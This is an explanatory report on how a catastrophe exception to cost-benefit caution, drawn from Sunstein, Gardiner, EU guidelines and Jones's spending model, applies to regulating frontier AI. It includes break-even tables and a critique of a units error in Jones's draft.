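# What a catastrophe exception to cost-benefit caution permits for frontier AI

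## What is the catastrophe exception, and what does it leave undecided about AI?

The precautionary principle comes from environmental and health law. Its core is that when scientists suspect a danger but have not confirmed it, the lack of proof is no reason to postpone protection. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives asbestos as one example. Regulators disregarded the chance that it caused lung disease because nobody had proved the link, and by the time researchers did, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

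The standard weak version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Governments agreed that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective steps to protect the environment. Principle 15 removes an excuse for doing nothing but doesn't specify what to do. Even critics of the precautionary principle accept this weak version.

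Strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid an activity until someone shows it to be safe. Under the World Charter for Nature, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1982, an activity should not proceed unless people fully understand its potential adverse effects. The Wingspread statement, written in 1998 by about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity and drops Rio's restriction to serious or irreversible damage. Some ordinary law already works this way. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) gives the examples of medicines, pesticides and food additives, which companies may not sell without prior approval.

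Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar and the best-known critic of strong precaution, argued in *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002) that precautions carry risks too, so a rule against running risks also rules out precautions. Long testing protects patients from bad drugs but also keeps good drugs from patients who need them. A country that gives up nuclear power will probably burn more coal. Expense alone may cause deaths, because it makes people poorer and poorer people tend to be less healthy. One of Sunstein's cases is a stricter limit on arsenic in American drinking water, which would cost over $200 million a year and might save more than 100 lives a year, or as few as six. On the most pessimistic estimate he cites, one death for every $7 million of regulatory cost, the expense could itself cause up to 30 deaths. Other estimates run as high as $50 million per death, and researchers dispute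 whether the effect exists. Since adopting the limit and rejecting it could each cause deaths, a rule against every possible harm forbids both.

### The exception

In *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein (2005) proposed replacing the precautionary principle with close attention to costs and benefits, but he kept special precautions for the most serious risks under a narrow "Anti-Catastrophe Principle." As stated in the chapter *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle* (2005), it applies to catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities. Faced with such risks, regulators "might well do best to follow maximin," which means identifying the worst-case scenarios and choosing the approach that eliminates the worst of them.

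A year later, Sunstein (2006) renamed the idea in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* and gave two further reasons for it. People sometimes fail to appreciate how large the expected loss from a true catastrophe is, and politicians delay precautions without good reason when the costs are immediate and the benefits are far off. Neither reason depends on the probabilities being unknown, so both would support some extra caution even where experts can estimate them. The exception is therefore a little wider than in the 2005 version, although it remains a limited concession by a critic.

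From here on, this report assumes that frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, qualifies for the exception. That is disputed, but even if it does qualify, governments would still have to decide what to do.

### Risk, uncertainty and the rules for choosing

The exception depends on some terms from decision theory and economics, starting with risk and Knightian uncertainty. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) illustrates the difference with an urn of 250 blue and green balls. You draw one ball, and win $1,000 if it is blue or pay $1,000 if it is green. If you know that 125 of the balls are blue, you face a risk, because you know the possible outcomes and the probability of each. If the owner won't tell you the mix, you know the possible outcomes but not how likely they are. This is Knightian uncertainty, named after the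 economist Frank Knight, who drew the distinction in 1921.

Some economists reject the distinction between risk and uncertainty. Milton Friedman thought we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event, because their choices imply one. Sunstein replies that one could infer probabilities from the behaviour of his two Labradors in the same way, and that this doesn't mean the dogs know the odds. He concedes that pure Knightian uncertainty is "pretty rare" in regulation. More often, officials have partial knowledge, for instance that the chance of a catastrophe lies between 1 and 5 percent.

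Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates it with a choice between an option that brings you either $100 or a bullet and one that brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Maximin selects the second, because a slap is better than a bullet, and it requires no information about probabilities. The rule is much less attractive when the worst outcomes are close together. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one option is worth 7 or 6 and the other 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, but that choice gives up the chance of 15 to avoid ending one point lower. This is one reason Sunstein attaches conditions to maximin, including limits on what a precaution may cost.

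Cost-benefit analysis compares all the gains and losses of a measure, usually in money, to see whether it does more good than harm. American regulators value the prevention of one expected death at about $10 million. If the arsenic limit saves six lives a year, its benefits come to $60 million, so it fails against a cost of $200 million. If it saves 100 lives, its benefits come to $1 billion and it passes easily. In *Costs and Benefits*, Sunstein (2005) defends the method less on grounds of economic efficiency than as a corrective to human error, since people misjudge the probability of dangers that come vividly to mind.

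Cost-effectiveness is a weaker test. It means reaching a given level of protection at the lowest cost, whether or not that level is worth the cost. Suppose a town has to meet the arsenic limit and can either filter its water or drill a new well. The cheaper option is cost-effective, even if the limit was a mistake. The governments at Rio wrote "cost-effective measures" into Principle 15. Read strictly, that phrase rules out wasteful spending but doesn't limit the total amount spent.

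### Trigger and remedy

A trigger is the condition under which governments may take special precautions. A remedy is the precaution they then take, including how strict it is and how long it lasts. Daniel Steel reports in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that philosophers who have analysed the principle's logic divide it in much the same way, into a condition about harm, a condition about knowledge and a proposed remedy. The first two together form the trigger.

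The European Commission's 2000 guidelines on the precautionary principle separate the decision whether to act from the decision how to act. A government that invokes the principle may pass a binding law, fund a research programme or just inform the public about a possible danger. The Commission thought a total ban disproportionate in some cases and the only possible response in others. It set no standard time limit, but said a measure should stay in force, with regular reviews, as long as the science remains inconclusive and society considers the risk too high.

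Climate change shows that people can agree on when a catastrophe exception might apply and still disagree about what to do. Gardiner and Sunstein both treat it as a candidate for maximin, because warming could be catastrophic and reliable probabilities for the worst cases may be missing. Gardiner holds that the cost of stabilising emissions, though large, is manageable for the world economy, and that the world should therefore pay it. Sunstein answers that a serious attempt to eliminate the worst case would mean far higher energy prices and probably significant increases in unemployment and poverty. The two questions overlap, because Gardiner makes a tolerable cost one of the conditions for using maximin at all. But Gardiner and Sunstein still disagree about how much to give up for protection, which the seriousness of the threat does not settle.

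The catastrophe exception also does not settle which measures to take. Under the Kyoto Protocol, most industrialised countries were to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to between 92 and 94 percent of the 1990 level. A person who fears climate catastrophe could consistently support that target, demand a much stricter one, or prefer to spend the money on resilience. The same person could appeal to the exception to support building more nuclear power plants to replace coal, while a neighbour who fears a reactor catastrophe could appeal to it to support closing them.

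People can even agree on every number and still choose differently. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells a case imagined by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which a lake is dying and scientists disagree about whether adding iron acetate would save it. The chemical would certainly harm animals that drink the water, which counts as a loss of 5, while the death of the lake counts as a loss of 12.

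| | The iron saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Maximin selects doing nothing, because its worst outcome is −12, while the worst outcome of adding the iron is −17. A rival rule, minimax regret, compares each outcome with the best one achievable in the same circumstances and selects the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. Adding the iron falls short by at most 5, while doing nothing falls short by 7 if the iron would have worked, so minimax regret selects adding the iron. Each rule has defenders who consider it the right interpretation of precaution.

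Sunstein's version of the exception has this problem too, even though it names maximin as the rule to follow. Maximin compares options by their worst outcomes, so it can't rank options whose worst outcomes are the same. Suppose three safety measures each make a catastrophe less likely, but none makes it impossible. The worst outcome is then the same catastrophe under all three, and maximin gives no reason to prefer any of them. The choice has to depend on something else, such as how much each measure reduces the likelihood of catastrophe or its price.

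In the 2024 essay, Sunstein counts AI among the possible cases for strong precaution. He concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more is imprudent, but he does not name the measures he has in mind. He also warns that eliminating AI's worst-case scenarios would forfeit extraordinary gains in money, health and safety.

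Four kinds of measures are the main candidates. Targeted safeguards address a specific dangerous capability or failure, such as a model's ability to help someone build a biological weapon, without restricting other AI development and use. Compute-threshold regulation places legal duties on developers who train a model with more than a set amount of computation, on the theory that the most dangerous models will be among those trained with the most. Liability and insurance rules make developers pay for the harm their models cause, and may require them to carry insurance so that they can pay. Pauses temporarily halt the training or release of some class of models, because developers agree to stop or a law or treaty forces them to.

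## How much may a precaution cost under the exception?

How much a precaution may cost depends on how much regulators know about the probability of the catastrophe. Sunstein's article *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) sets out three versions of the Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, each of which justifies more spending than the one before.

In the most modest version, regulators value a catastrophe at its expected value, the size of the loss multiplied by its probability. Sunstein's example is a one-in-a-million chance that 200 million people die, which gives 200 expected deaths. At $6 million for each death prevented, removing the danger is worth up to $1.2 billion. At today's figure of about $10 million, it would be worth about $2 billion, and a measure that only halved the probability would be worth half as much. This is ordinary cost-benefit analysis, and it leads to extra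 precaution only because people tend to treat a one-in-a-million chance as zero.

The limit is definite, but it is only as reliable as the estimates behind it. In a review essay for the journal *Ethics*, Sunstein (2005) describes how Richard Posner, an American judge and a founder of the economic analysis of law, applied the method to a particle accelerator at Brookhaven in New York State. There is a remote chance that such a powerful accelerator would produce a kind of matter that converts whatever it touches and so destroys the Earth. Posner put the probability at 1 in 10 million and the loss of the human race at $600 trillion. Counting that risk turned the accelerator's net value from a gain of $400 million into a loss of $100 million, and Posner concluded that nobody should build it. But he called his probability "arbitrary", and his $600 trillion rests on a value of only $50,000 per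 life, which he considered conservative. At $6 million per life, the loss would be 120 times as large.

The middle version adds a premium to the expected value. Homeowners do something similar when they pay more for fire insurance than fires cost them on average. Posner thinks any sensible precautionary principle amounts to cost-benefit analysis with some risk aversion, which leaves a margin of safety against the dangers that worry people most. With a premium of 50 percent, regulators could spend $1.8 billion on Sunstein's example instead of $1.2 billion. But the arithmetic doesn't determine whether the premium should be 5, 50 or 500 percent.

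The strongest version is maximin, which applies to catastrophes whose probability nobody knows. Regulators then have no probability to multiply the 200 million deaths by, so no calculation limits what they may spend. An article on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, applies this version to AI. It argues that governments may regulate a new technology with uncertain costs and benefits if doing so reduces a meaningful risk of catastrophe. As stated, that rule sets no limit on what the regulation may cost.

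In the *Ethics* essay, Sunstein illustrates this problem with two cases. If nations could end the danger of catastrophic warming by each paying $2 million into a fund, they should obviously do so. If they could end it only by halving living standards worldwide, maximin would still favour acting, but Sunstein doubts that this would be reasonable. He would first want evidence that the catastrophe has a demonstrable and "not-so-low" probability. Without that evidence, he would take cheaper steps and fund more research. This requirement makes the most expensive measures depend on a probability, although the principle is for cases where nobody can supply one.

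### Deciding with partial knowledge

Complete ignorance of the odds is rare, and partial knowledge is often enough to decide. For such cases, Sunstein recommends break-even analysis in his 2024 essay on Knightian uncertainty, which means working out how much a measure would have to achieve for its benefits to equal its costs. One of his examples is a regulation, perhaps on cybersecurity, that costs $100 million. Analysts know only that its benefits lie between $150 million and $5 billion. The government should adopt it, because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost.

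The same reasoning can count against a precaution. Sunstein's other example is a new technology, perhaps fracking or certain uses of AI, that costs society $500 million and yields benefits of between $600 million and $500 billion. A ban would be a mistake because it would sacrifice at least $100 million in net benefits, and possibly almost $500 billion.

Sunstein's two examples are easy because the benefits exceed the costs across the whole range, whatever the probabilities. Suppose instead that the cybersecurity regulation would bring benefits of either $50 million or $5 billion. It would break even if the chance of the larger benefit were just over 1 percent. An official who couldn't name the probability but was confident it exceeded 2 percent could still approve the regulation.

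Break-even analysis fails when the range of possible costs and benefits is too wide. Sunstein imagines a technology whose costs could range from zero to $900 billion, or far more if it wipes out humanity, and whose benefits could range from zero to $900 billion, or perhaps $2 trillion. If officials know nothing about the probabilities, they can't tell which side of the break-even point they are on. They could treat every outcome as equally likely, but Sunstein rejects this as arbitrary, since someone who knows nothing about the odds has no more reason to assume they are equal than to assume anything else. That leaves maximin, so it matters when following it is reasonable.

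### The conditions for maximin

The philosopher John Rawls relied on maximin in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), but he considered it suitable only in special circumstances, which have three features:

1. The chooser cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes, or is extremely unsure of them.
2. The chooser cares very little about gaining anything above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The other options have outcomes that one "can hardly accept".

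Rawls thought the case for maximin is clearest when all three features hold to the highest degree.

Gardiner applied these conditions to environmental policy in what he calls the Rawlsian Core Precautionary Principle. If the outcome may be disastrous, nobody has reliable probabilities, and people care little about what they would give up, they should avoid the worst case. He added that the threat must be realistic, since otherwise any imaginable disaster would qualify. He thought climate change and genetically modified crops were good candidates. The social theorist Jon Elster had earlier made a similar argument about nuclear power, for choices between options whose best outcomes are equally good. Sunstein remarks that genetically modified crops and nuclear power now look badly out of date as examples. He thinks this is a warning about applying the argument to particular technologies, but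 doesn't refute it.

If frontier AI falls under the exception, the conditions about disaster and unknown probabilities hold. The condition about gains is much harder to meet, because few people would say they care little about what AI could do for medicine or incomes.

That condition also exposes Gardiner's principle to the objection that it is trivial. People don't need a principle to know that they should spend a dollar to remove a possible catastrophe. Real disputes arise because precautions are expensive. To eliminate the worst pandemic scenarios, governments might have to keep people at home indefinitely. Each further precaution may also cost more or achieve less than the last, which counts against doing everything possible.

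Sunstein's response to this objection has changed. In 2005 he called the condition about gains "too stringent" and proposed to abandon it, arguing that following maximin makes sense even when the costs are significant and people mind paying them. In 2024 he was more hesitant. He noted that some writers defend maximin even where it is costly, but called their claim "not obviously right".

Economists also object that only someone infinitely averse to risk would follow maximin. Suppose one option offers a 99.9999 percent chance of great wealth and a tiny chance of something terrible, while another is certain to turn out badly, with a 40 percent chance of something just short of terrible. Maximin favors the second option, which hardly anyone would choose. Sunstein answers that the example assumes known probabilities, whereas maximin is for cases without them. But he accepts that the objection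 has some force where regulators know a range. If they know that the chance of disaster is between 0.02 and 0.05 percent, unqualified maximin could still require them to eliminate the risk at any cost.

### How much worse, and what is lost?

In the 2024 essay, Gardiner's condition becomes a comparison. Regulators should ask how bad the worst case is compared with other bad outcomes, and what they would lose by following maximin.

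Suppose that allowing a new technology could bring anything from a gain of $2 billion a year to a loss of $10 million, compared with banning it. Under maximin, regulators would choose the ban, because no change is better than losing $10 million. But $10 million is a small loss for a large country, and $2 billion a year is a lot to give up. Sunstein thinks regulators might then reject maximin, or even follow the opposite rule, maximax, which selects the option with the best possible outcome. If the worst case were millions of deaths, the ban would be far more attractive.

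Officials can do all of this without probabilities, but they need some idea of how much worse one outcome is than another. Sunstein concedes that they may lack even that. For example, they may find it hard to compare the deaths in a pandemic with the harm done by enormous spending to control it.

Regulators also have to consider how spending on one danger would limit what they can spend on others. Sunstein imagines a society that faces 10, 20 or 1,000 potentially catastrophic hazards of unknown probability. It also faces an equal number of hazards that are bad or extremely bad but not catastrophic, some of them 90 percent likely. If it follows maximin, it must spend heavily on every potential catastrophe, and paying for even one could leave nothing for the harms that will almost certainly happen. People who invoke maximin for AI therefore have to consider that others may invoke it for pandemics,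 climate change and terrorism, which Sunstein also mentions as possible cases.

He concludes, without claiming to have proved it, that maximin makes most sense when the worst case is much worse under one option than under the other, when the options don't differ hugely in what people stand to gain, and when following the rule doesn't cause extremely significant losses. In the hardest cases, he thinks no simple rule will do and officials have to use their judgment. He also doesn't demand a precise balance. If people facing a possible catastrophe take too many precautions, he says, "well, so be it." He would accept some overspending on safety, but not a ruinous amount.

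A permanent ban on frontier AI would forfeit so much that it would be hard to reconcile with Sunstein's conditions. If a government only required developers to test their models for one dangerous capability before release, the country would still get most of AI's benefits, perhaps a few weeks later. A critic couldn't defeat that requirement by citing the total value of AI, because only the value that the requirement would sacrifice counts against it.

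### Cost-effectiveness or cost-benefit analysis?

Legal scholars disagree about what this work implies for AI. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk that AI causes human extinction. They read Sunstein as requiring only that governments choose the least costly means of achieving their ends when catastrophe threatens, not that they conduct cost-benefit analysis. They point out that the Rio Declaration also calls for cost-effective measures, and that the United Nations climate convention calls for measures that secure global benefits "at the lowest possible cost".

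If cost-effectiveness were the only requirement, halving living standards worldwide would be acceptable as long as there were no cheaper way to remove the danger.

The legal scholar John McGinnis takes nearly the opposite view. In *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat* (2022), he finds "an overwhelming case" against regulating AI for existential risks at present, partly because regulators could not tell which lines of research create them. In passages that Druzin and colleagues quote, he contrasts the certain and substantial benefits of AI with the lack of any consensus that existential risks exist. He would postpone regulation until regulators know more. He also draws support from the criticism in *Laws of Fear* that strong precaution neglects the benefits of innovation.

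Sunstein's own writing does not support the view that a precaution need only be cost-effective. Druzin and colleagues rely on two phrases from *Laws of Fear*, one about choosing the least costly means and one about the good sense of "a large margin of safety". Both ideas also appear in the *Ethics* essay, where Sunstein attaches four qualifications to the Anti-Catastrophe Principle. One is cost-effectiveness, and another is that "costs matter", since the extent of precautions "cannot reasonably be divorced from their expense." The remark about a large margin of safety immediately follows that sentence. He also endorses the principle "at least when the costs of reducing those dangers are not huge" and the spending doesn't take resources from more pressing problems.

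Sunstein's 2024 essay is even clearer, proposing a rough cost-benefit analysis of whether to follow maximin at all. Under this approach, a government could find the cheapest way to eliminate a worst case and still decide against it because the losses would be too great.

Druzin and colleagues are right on a narrower point: Sunstein doesn't require regulators to show that the expected benefits of a precaution exceed its costs, which they couldn't do without probabilities. Regulators do have to compare the size of the possible outcomes and avoid extreme losses. This standard is more demanding than cost-effectiveness but less demanding than full cost-benefit analysis.

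McGinnis's point about the lack of consensus on existential risk bears on whether AI belongs under the exception. Once AI is under it, uncertainty about the risk is part of the case for acting, which weakens his argument. His other two points still stand. If regulators can't tell dangerous research from harmless research, they may restrict the wrong projects and lose the benefits without preventing any harm. They also have to count slower progress as a loss.

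McGinnis's advice to wait is harder to assess. Sunstein notes that American guidance in force until 2023 allowed agencies to defer a decision while researchers gathered data, but warned that delay has costs. Agencies often cannot calculate those costs because they lack the information they are waiting for. McGinnis's chapter came out in July 2022, four months before the release of ChatGPT, so some of the waiting he recommended has already happened.

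### Proportionality in European law

European law requires precautions to be proportionate. Under the European Commission's 2000 guidelines, a measure must not be disproportionate to the level of protection society has chosen, and it must not aim at zero risk. The Commission also wants regulators to consider less restrictive alternatives that give equivalent protection, such as tighter controls, reduced exposure, provisional limits or a safer substitute.

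Taken alone, this is close to a cost-effectiveness test. The Commission calls the choice of an acceptable level of risk "eminently political". A society that chose an extremely high level of protection could therefore call an extremely expensive measure proportionate.

But the guidelines separately require regulators to examine the benefits and costs of both action and inaction. Druzin and colleagues cite the Commission's statement that this examination can't be reduced to an economic cost-benefit analysis. The Commission adds, however, that it should include one where appropriate and possible. Under the guidelines, regulators should also consider whether a measure works and whether the public accepts it. They should give the protection of health more weight than economic considerations, but the guidelines don't support ignoring economic losses.

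The Commission also says that when regulators assess proportionality, they must count damage that will appear only in ten or twenty years or will fall on future generations, because they can reduce the risk only at the time of exposure. But it also asks for consistency, meaning that precautions taken where the science is incomplete should be comparable in scope and nature to those that governments already take in equivalent areas where the science is complete. A government that wanted far heavier restrictions on AI than on other technologies capable of comparable harm would have to explain the difference.

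### Five tests for a precaution

Sunstein's conditions and the Commission's guidelines yield five tests for any measure that someone defends under the catastrophe exception.

1. Does the measure reduce the catastrophic risk? The Commission requires that a measure make it possible to achieve the chosen level of protection. Sunstein criticises Posner on similar grounds. Posner wanted new taxes on greenhouse gases to force innovation, but offered few numbers, and Sunstein replies that it should at least be possible to measure how far such taxes would cut emissions. The Kyoto Protocol shows how little a costly measure can achieve. The economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer put the total cost of global warming at around $4 trillion and the benefits of the protocol at $108 billion, less than 3 percent of that.

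2. Does a cheaper means exist? This is Sunstein's requirement of cost-effectiveness. The Commission's search for less restrictive alternatives extends it from money to other burdens. The savings can be very large. Nordhaus and Boyer estimated that Kyoto would cost $59 billion if countries could trade emission rights worldwide and $884 billion if they couldn't trade at all. With global trading the protocol would have cost less than its $108 billion in benefits, and without trading about eight times as much as them.

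3. What is lost? This is one of Sunstein's two questions from 2024, and he asks it together with how much worse the worst case is. The more terrible the outcome that a measure prevents, the more a society can reasonably give up for it, short of extreme losses. Sunstein also wants regulators to consider who pays, and to avoid extreme burdens on those least able to bear them. Anyone who thinks that the exception requires only cost-effectiveness will leave this test out.

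4. Does the measure create a catastrophic risk of its own? Sunstein thinks it makes no sense to avert one catastrophe by steps that threaten another. He adds that where the danger is human extinction, an equally serious risk on the other side is unlikely. The test will therefore exclude few measures that really do prevent extinction. It could exclude a restriction on AI that mainly moved the work to less careful developers, because the restriction might then increase the danger it was supposed to reduce.

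5. Can the government reverse the measure? The regular reviews that the Commission asks for are useful only if regulators can then change or abolish the measure. The Commission also refers to the World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and on animal and plant health. Governments that act on insufficient evidence under that agreement must seek the missing information and review the measure within a reasonable period. The Commission adds that they shouldn't use tight budgets or political priorities as an excuse for excessive delay. Reversible measures also have option value, the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known. But Sunstein points out that every decision is irreversible in some sense, even the decision to play tennis at 11 this morning, so the test has to concern large and lasting effects. A government can repeal a rule that delayed new medicines, but the repeal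 comes too late for patients who died in the meantime.

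## What do the numbers say when AI risk is put through cost-benefit analysis?

Critics of precaution usually recommend cost-benefit analysis instead. Applied to AI, it can justify very large spending on safety because so many lives are at stake, but only if the spending reduces the risk. The Stanford economist Charles Jones tried to calculate the right amount in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025).

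Jones begins with Covid-19, which posed a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent to Americans. In response, they cut back on economic activity and gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP. Many experts think AI is at least as dangerous over the next decade. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on how the question was worded.

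Jones assumes a 1 percent risk of death from AI. At $10 million per life, removing that risk is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person of about $85,000. The payment protects all of a person's remaining years, so Jones spreads it over the 10 or 20 years before the danger arrives, which gives roughly 5 to 10 percent of income a year. That much would be worth paying to remove the risk entirely, but how much to spend in practice depends on how far each dollar lowers it.

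### Jones's model

In the model, a typical person divides income between consumption, c, and safety, x. At the end of the period AI kills everyone with probability δ(x), which falls as people spend more on safety. If AI doesn't kill everyone, the person goes on to enjoy the rest of life, whose present value is V. The person should keep spending until the last dollar of safety is worth exactly as much as the last dollar of consumption:

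u′(c) = −δ′(x) × V

The left side is the value of one more dollar of consumption. The right side is the drop in extinction risk from one more dollar of safety, multiplied by the value of the life it protects. Multiplying both sides by x and dividing them by u′(c) × c gives Jones's main condition:

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Here s is the share of income spent on safety, so s / (1 − s) is safety spending divided by consumption. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1 percent. Risk is the probability of extinction. The value of life is the dollar value of a person's remaining years divided by yearly consumption.

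Jones first tries this with round numbers. A value of $10 million is about 180 times the $56,000 that the average American consumes in a year. He assumes a risk of 1 percent and an effectiveness of 0.01, which means that if everyone spent 1 percent more, the risk would fall from 1 percent to 0.9999 percent. Multiplying these gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, so he concludes that at least 1.8 percent of GDP could be worth spending.

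The full model replaces the fixed effectiveness with a curve. Part of the risk is impossible to remove, and the rest shrinks as spending grows, with each further dollar achieving less than the one before. Jones's baseline has these values:

- Without any safety spending, the risk of extinction is 1 percent, and it arrives after ten years.
- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- Spending one full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, which would bring the risk down to 0.75 percent.
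- A life is worth $10 million today. After ten years have passed and with a discount of 1 percent a year, that comes to about 120 years of consumption.
- Future generations count for nothing.

With these values, the best amount to spend is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Jones then changes one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | Best spending (share of GDP per year) | Remaining risk |
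|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| The danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation of equal size also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

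Sometimes the best amount of safety spending is zero. Jones tests for this roughly by multiplying three numbers: the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, the number of years, and the amount people would pay, in years of GDP, to remove all of that risk. If the product is below 1, even the first dollar spent on safety brings less than a dollar of benefit. In the baseline the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. It falls below 1 if spending is one-fifth as effective, or if the initial risk is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent.

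Because many of the inputs are uncertain, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn values. For example, the risk ranged from 0 to 2 percent, and the share of it that spending could remove ranged from none to all. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was zero in about a third of the simulations and at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of them. Jones's later version, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), a chapter in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, keeps the main conclusion that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios. In an article from Stanford GSB (2026), the business school where he teaches, Jones adds that a 1 percent chance of doom is enough to accept this conclusion, without believing the chance is 90 percent.

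### Do future generations have to count?

Some arguments for preventing extinction rest on the enormous number of people who might live in the future. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley argue that governments should not rely on these arguments. Many people reject the premise that it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed. The premise also implies that governments should impose extreme sacrifices on people alive today for minuscule reductions in risk, which voters wouldn't accept.

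Shulman and Thornley propose using ordinary cost-benefit analysis that counts only the present generation. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. For the risk over the next 100 years, they use estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord: 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for nuclear war. Together these give a risk of at least 17 percent per century, or about 1.85 percent per decade if the risk is constant. Since 5 billion is about five ninths of the world's population, an average American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. Shulman and Thornley conclude that many available measures would pass a cost-benefit test, and that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. They also think this policy would reduce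 the risk of extinction by almost as much as one that gave great weight to the far future.

AI accounts for more than half of this total. With Ord's 10 percent estimate for AI alone, the same calculation gives an American about a 0.6 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe within a decade. Shulman and Thornley call the AI estimates the most speculative of the three and concede that the risk may be lower this decade than in later ones. Ord's figure also covers any catastrophe that destroys humanity's long-term potential, which could include a permanent loss of control that doesn't kill billions. But the argument doesn't depend on an accurate estimate because, as Shulman and Thornley point out, it is often enough that the risk exceeds some low value.

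### The break-even formula

Break-even analysis shows how low that value can be. For a catastrophe that would kill everyone in a country, the formula is:

required risk reduction = cost / (people × value of a statistical life)

The United States has about 340 million people, whose lives are worth $3,400 trillion at $10 million each. A measure that costs $10 billion would therefore break even if it lowered the probability of a catastrophe that killed all of them by about 3 in a million, for instance from 1 percent to 0.9997 percent. This is equivalent to preventing 1,000 expected deaths.

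How demanding this is depends on the size of the risk.

| Cost | Required risk reduction | Share of a 1% risk | Share of a 1-in-10,000 risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 3 in 100 million | 0.0003% | 0.03% |
| $10 billion | 3 in a million | 0.03% | 3% |
| $290 billion (1% of GDP for a year) | 85 in a million | 0.85% | 85% |
| $2.9 trillion (1% of GDP for ten years) | 850 in a million | 8.5% | impossible |

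Someone who thinks the risk is only 1 in 10,000 could therefore support the $10 billion measure, but would have to reject spending 1 percent of GDP for a decade, because even eliminating the risk wouldn't be worth that much money. The formula leaves out property damage and deaths abroad, and counting them would lower the required risk reduction. If the catastrophe would kill only a tenth of the population, the required reduction is ten times as large.

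Brian Jackson and David Frelinger follow a similar logic in *Valuing and Assessing Prevention and Preparedness for Potential Artificial Intelligence Disasters*, a report for the American research organisation RAND (October 2025). They ask under what conditions the benefits of preventing, mitigating or responding to AI disasters would justify the costs, rather than starting from a probability. The disasters range from industrial accidents, through attacks on the scale of September 11, to human extinction.

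This range matters because preventing smaller disasters can justify a measure without any assumption about extinction. In 2024 a faulty update from the cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. A later RAND paper on resilience to AI accidents puts the cost at more than $5 billion for American firms and about $13 billion worldwide. A $10 billion precaution would pay for itself if it prevented two AI failures that each did as much damage to American firms as the CrowdStrike update.

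Skeptics also use break-even analysis, usually to show that a government is spending too much. *Countering Terrorism in the United States* (2017), from the libertarian Cato Institute, calculates that $72 billion of yearly counterterrorism spending has to prevent about 4,800 deaths a year to break even, at $15 million per life. Islamist terrorists had killed about seven people a year in the United States since September 11. We don't know how many they would have killed without the spending, but 4,800 looks very high by comparison. Nobody can make even this rough comparison for an AI catastrophe, because none has happened.

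As a partial substitute, Daniel Carpenter (2026) proposes in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that the federal government require insurers to put a price on the most severe AI risks, as it has for years required them to do for hypothetical terrorist attacks. This would improve estimates of what a disaster would cost, but officials would still have to judge how much a precaution reduces the chance of one.

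### A mistake in Jones's calculation

Jones's figures fail the break-even test. A year of American GDP is about $29 trillion, so spending that much has to lower the risk by 0.85 percentage points to break even. In Jones's baseline, that spending lowers the risk by only 0.25 points, from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. Yet he recommends spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, or 1.58 years of GDP. He estimates that people would pay only 0.6 of a year's GDP to eliminate all the removable risk, and his recommended spending removes two thirds of it.

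The cause is a mismatch of units in the March 2025 draft. Jones measures safety spending as a share of ten years' income but the value of life in single years of consumption. This overstates the value of life tenfold relative to the cost of protecting it. With both in the same units, the best level of safety spending in the baseline is zero, or about 3 percent of GDP a year if one future generation of equal size also counts. The other results in the table and the simulation average of 8.1 percent are too high for the same reason, so the draft's model does not support spending at least 1 percent of GDP in most scenarios.

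The rough estimate of 1.8 percent shrinks as well, to about 0.18 percent of GDP a year over a decade, or around $50 billion a year. It stays above zero, unlike the corrected baseline, because it fixes effectiveness at 0.01, which implies that the first dollars lower the risk a great deal and later ones much less. In the full model, the first dollars achieve only a little more than later ones. So whether the right budget is nothing or tens of billions of dollars depends on how much the first and best safety measures would lower the risk.

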